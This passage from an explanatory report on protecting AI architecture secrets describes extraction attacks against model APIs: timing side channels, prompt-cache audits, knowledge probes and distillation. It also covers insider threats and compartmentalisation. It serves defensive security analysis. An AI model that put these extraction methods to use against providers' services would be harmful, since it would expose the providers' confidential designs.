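where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* the length of the prompt and *d* the width. The attacker estimates the constants *α* and *β* by timing public models. Timing the target with prompts of several lengths then gives *L* × *d*. For a model with Mistral 7B's dimensions, this is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. An attacker who knows the width can divide by it and get 32 layers, but one who has overestimated the width by 23 per cent gets 26.

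For models with at least 3 billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues' estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about half on average, even when they used the correct width. They ran the test models themselves, without the queues and unknown hardware of a commercial service. The method also assumes a conventional design. Models from the Qwen 3.5 family needed a different value of *β*, and the estimate of parameter count assumes the typical proportions of a Llama-style model. NightVision can estimate the dimensions of a familiar architecture, but a new kind of layer would probably just make its estimates wrong.

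Timing can also help show whether a model is a decoder-only transformer or an encoder. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined services that save work by storing the keys and values from recent prompts. In a decoder-only transformer, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so two prompts with the same beginning can share stored results even if their endings differ. In an encoder, every token attends to the whole text, so a different ending also changes the results for the beginning. If a service responds faster to a prompt that shares only its beginning with a recent one, that is evidence that the model is decoder-only.

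Gu and colleagues sent prompts of about 5,000 tokens to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. Replies tended to be faster when the first 95 per cent of a prompt matched an earlier one. This is good evidence that the model is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not made public.

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported their results. Some, for instance, stopped sharing stored prompts between organisations. That protects each customer's prompts from other customers, but it doesn't hide the model's design, because a customer can run the test using only their own prompts.

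### Estimating size from knowledge

A model's knowledge of obscure facts gives a rough idea of its size. A model can't deduce the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store the year in its weights, and a larger model has room for more such facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 public models of known size on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity.

The resulting estimates have a 90 per cent prediction interval of about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion parameters gives a range of about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Estimates based on a service's speed and prices are also uncertain, by a factor of two or more. A provider can hardly prevent the knowledge test without making its model less useful, but the test reveals little about architecture because very different designs can have the same number of parameters.

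### Distillation copies behaviour

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another. The developer collects the original's answers to many prompts and adjusts the new model until it gives similar ones. This works better if the original also gives probabilities, because "cat" at 70 per cent and "dog" at 25 per cent contains more information than "cat" alone.

Like the small imitation models mentioned in the section on edge devices, the new model doesn't need to have the same architecture as the original. Someone could distil a model with a secret kind of layer into an ordinary transformer and never learn that the layer existed. They would benefit from the layer's effect on the answers, but couldn't use the idea in their next model.

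Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation from reasoning models among the innovations behind DeepSeek's results. Developers can also distil their own models, so using the technique doesn't show that a company copied anyone. If a rival's model behaves like the original, that is not evidence that the design leaked either.

A thief who only wants a useful model may do better with distillation than with any of the attacks above. Carlini and colleagues, who stole part of a model, leave open whether doing so adds much to the threat that distillation already poses.

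### People and documents

Employees can reveal far more than a model's answers can. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently described human intelligence, or getting secrets from people, as the highest-priority threat. The methods include bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a spy among a company's job applicants. Employees also often give secrets away by accident in casual conversations or conference talks.

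This finding comes from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten contributed remotely. They marked which attacks each class of adversary could carry out and which defenders could prevent, and the researchers converted the totals into five-point scores. Eight experts also gave interviews. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, though some had more than one specialism. The scores are judgements of what is feasible, so they do not show how often such thefts happen.

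Still, the reasoning behind the finding is convincing. Unlike a large file of weights, a design can leak in a conversation, and a company can't make someone who leaves forget it.

Documents make the problem worse because the same idea may appear in code, slides, design notes and chat messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets, such as passwords. They also warn that an internal AI assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal a restricted project to an employee who asks it a question.

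### The two security scales in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), adapts RAND's five levels into separate scales for weights and algorithmic secrets. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the corresponding adversary from stealing them within two months. To reach the same level for secrets, it must have the same chance of losing no more than 1 of the 10 most important kilobytes from the past month.

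A kilobyte of English is about 170 words, or a little over a minute of speech. Dean compares that kilobyte with 2 terabytes for the weights and says the weights are about a million times larger, but by these figures they are two billion times larger.

Dean expected leading American companies to reach level 3 for weights in 2026, but not for secrets. Dean thought even an amateur might have succeeded in stealing important secrets in 2025, for example by paying an office cleaner $5,000. Dean also assumed that about 2,000 employees would have access to important secrets in 2026 and that 1 per cent of them, or 20 people, would be spies or under coercion. The percentage is extrapolated from a rough rate for the Manhattan Project, so it is very uncertain.

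Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A company with ten valuable one-kilobyte ideas fails the test for secrets if more than one of them leaks, even though the others are safe.

A later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues supports the direction of the forecast. They also use separate scales for weights and insights, conclude that insights are harder to protect, and give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. They cite Dean's forecast, so the agreement is not fully independent. They don't grade any actual company, so their study can't confirm the forecast's dates. That would require a record of thefts and attempted thefts, which companies have little reason to publish.

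### Limiting who knows what

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to the secrets they need. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing research only with the relevant teams. At level 3, companies keep lists of who may know what, and at level 4 they encrypt each compartment separately. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

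If each employee has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, as Dean assumes, the chance that at least one is compromised is 87 per cent in a group of 200 and 18 per cent in a group of 20. A company therefore protects a new architecture much better by telling only 20 people about it, if 20 are enough to build and run the model. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, so strict compartments can slow down the work they are meant to protect.

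### Publication, staff moves and rediscovery

Companies also reveal designs on purpose, in papers and talks. Even an announcement without technical details can help competitors, because they learn that an approach works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Their level 4 includes reviews of employees' publications and social media posts.

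A competitor can hire someone who knows the design. The former employer can hold an exit interview, collect the laptop and remind the employee of any confidentiality agreement. An honest employee will not hand over code or describe the secret layer, but will remember which kinds of experiment failed and avoid repeating them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate former employees as a risk that even the least capable adversaries could exploit.

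Researchers who work on similar problems with similar tools can reach the same architecture without any leak. Something similar happened with a security flaw when two groups found the attack on output scores at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues thought malicious actors would probably find it too.

Suppose four rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a company's secret idea in any three-month period. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 34 per cent within three months and 57 per cent within six. If the first rival to find the idea also keeps it secret, the company loses its lead over that rival but not over the other three.

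### Whether hardware protection is still worthwhile

One could argue that there is little point in sealing the hardware if the design will leak anyway. But the channels differ a lot in what they reveal, to whom, and at what cost:

| Channel | What it reveals | Who can use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores with biases | Exact width and a scrambled last layer | Customers, until providers restricted access | $1 to $800 for the width |
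| Single probabilities and timing | Rough width, depth and size | Customers of services that give log-probabilities | Hundreds of billions of tokens |
| Stored prompts | Whether the model is decoder-only | Customers of services that reuse stored prompts | Hundreds of timed requests |
| Obscure facts | Size, within a factor of about three | Any customer | About 1,400 questions |
| Distillation | Behaviour, but not the design | Any customer | Many answers and a training run |
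| Employees | Possibly the whole idea and the reasons for it | Whoever can reach and persuade them | From nothing to a long spying operation |
| Rediscovery | The idea, perhaps in another form | Rivals with good researchers | The rival's own research |
| Unencrypted model on a machine | A complete working design and the weights | Whoever controls the machine | Often minutes to days of work |

Protecting the hardware is still worthwhile even though some attacks work through a model's answers. Those attacks reveal a few dimensions, mostly of designs that are already familiar, while someone who reads an unencrypted model can copy a new kind of layer exactly.

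Leaks by employees support the objection better, because employees can explain things that even a complete copy of the model does not contain. The benefit of hardware security depends on how likely other leaks are. If the design has a 20 per cent chance of leaking through people in a given year, and an independent 20 per cent chance of leaking through machines, the total risk is 36 per cent, and perfect hardware security would reduce it to 20 per cent. If the chance of a leak through people is 80 per cent instead, perfect hardware security only reduces the total from 84 per cent to 80 per cent. Nobody knows the real percentages, but a company that lets thousands of employees read its architecture code is probably closer to the second case, and should restrict that access before it pays for sealed accelerators.

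This calculation understates the value of hardware protection because it treats any leak as a total loss. A state that recruits an engineer may keep the design to itself, while a customer who opens a machine could be a competitor or publish what they find. Sealed hardware also protects the weights, which no employee can memorise.
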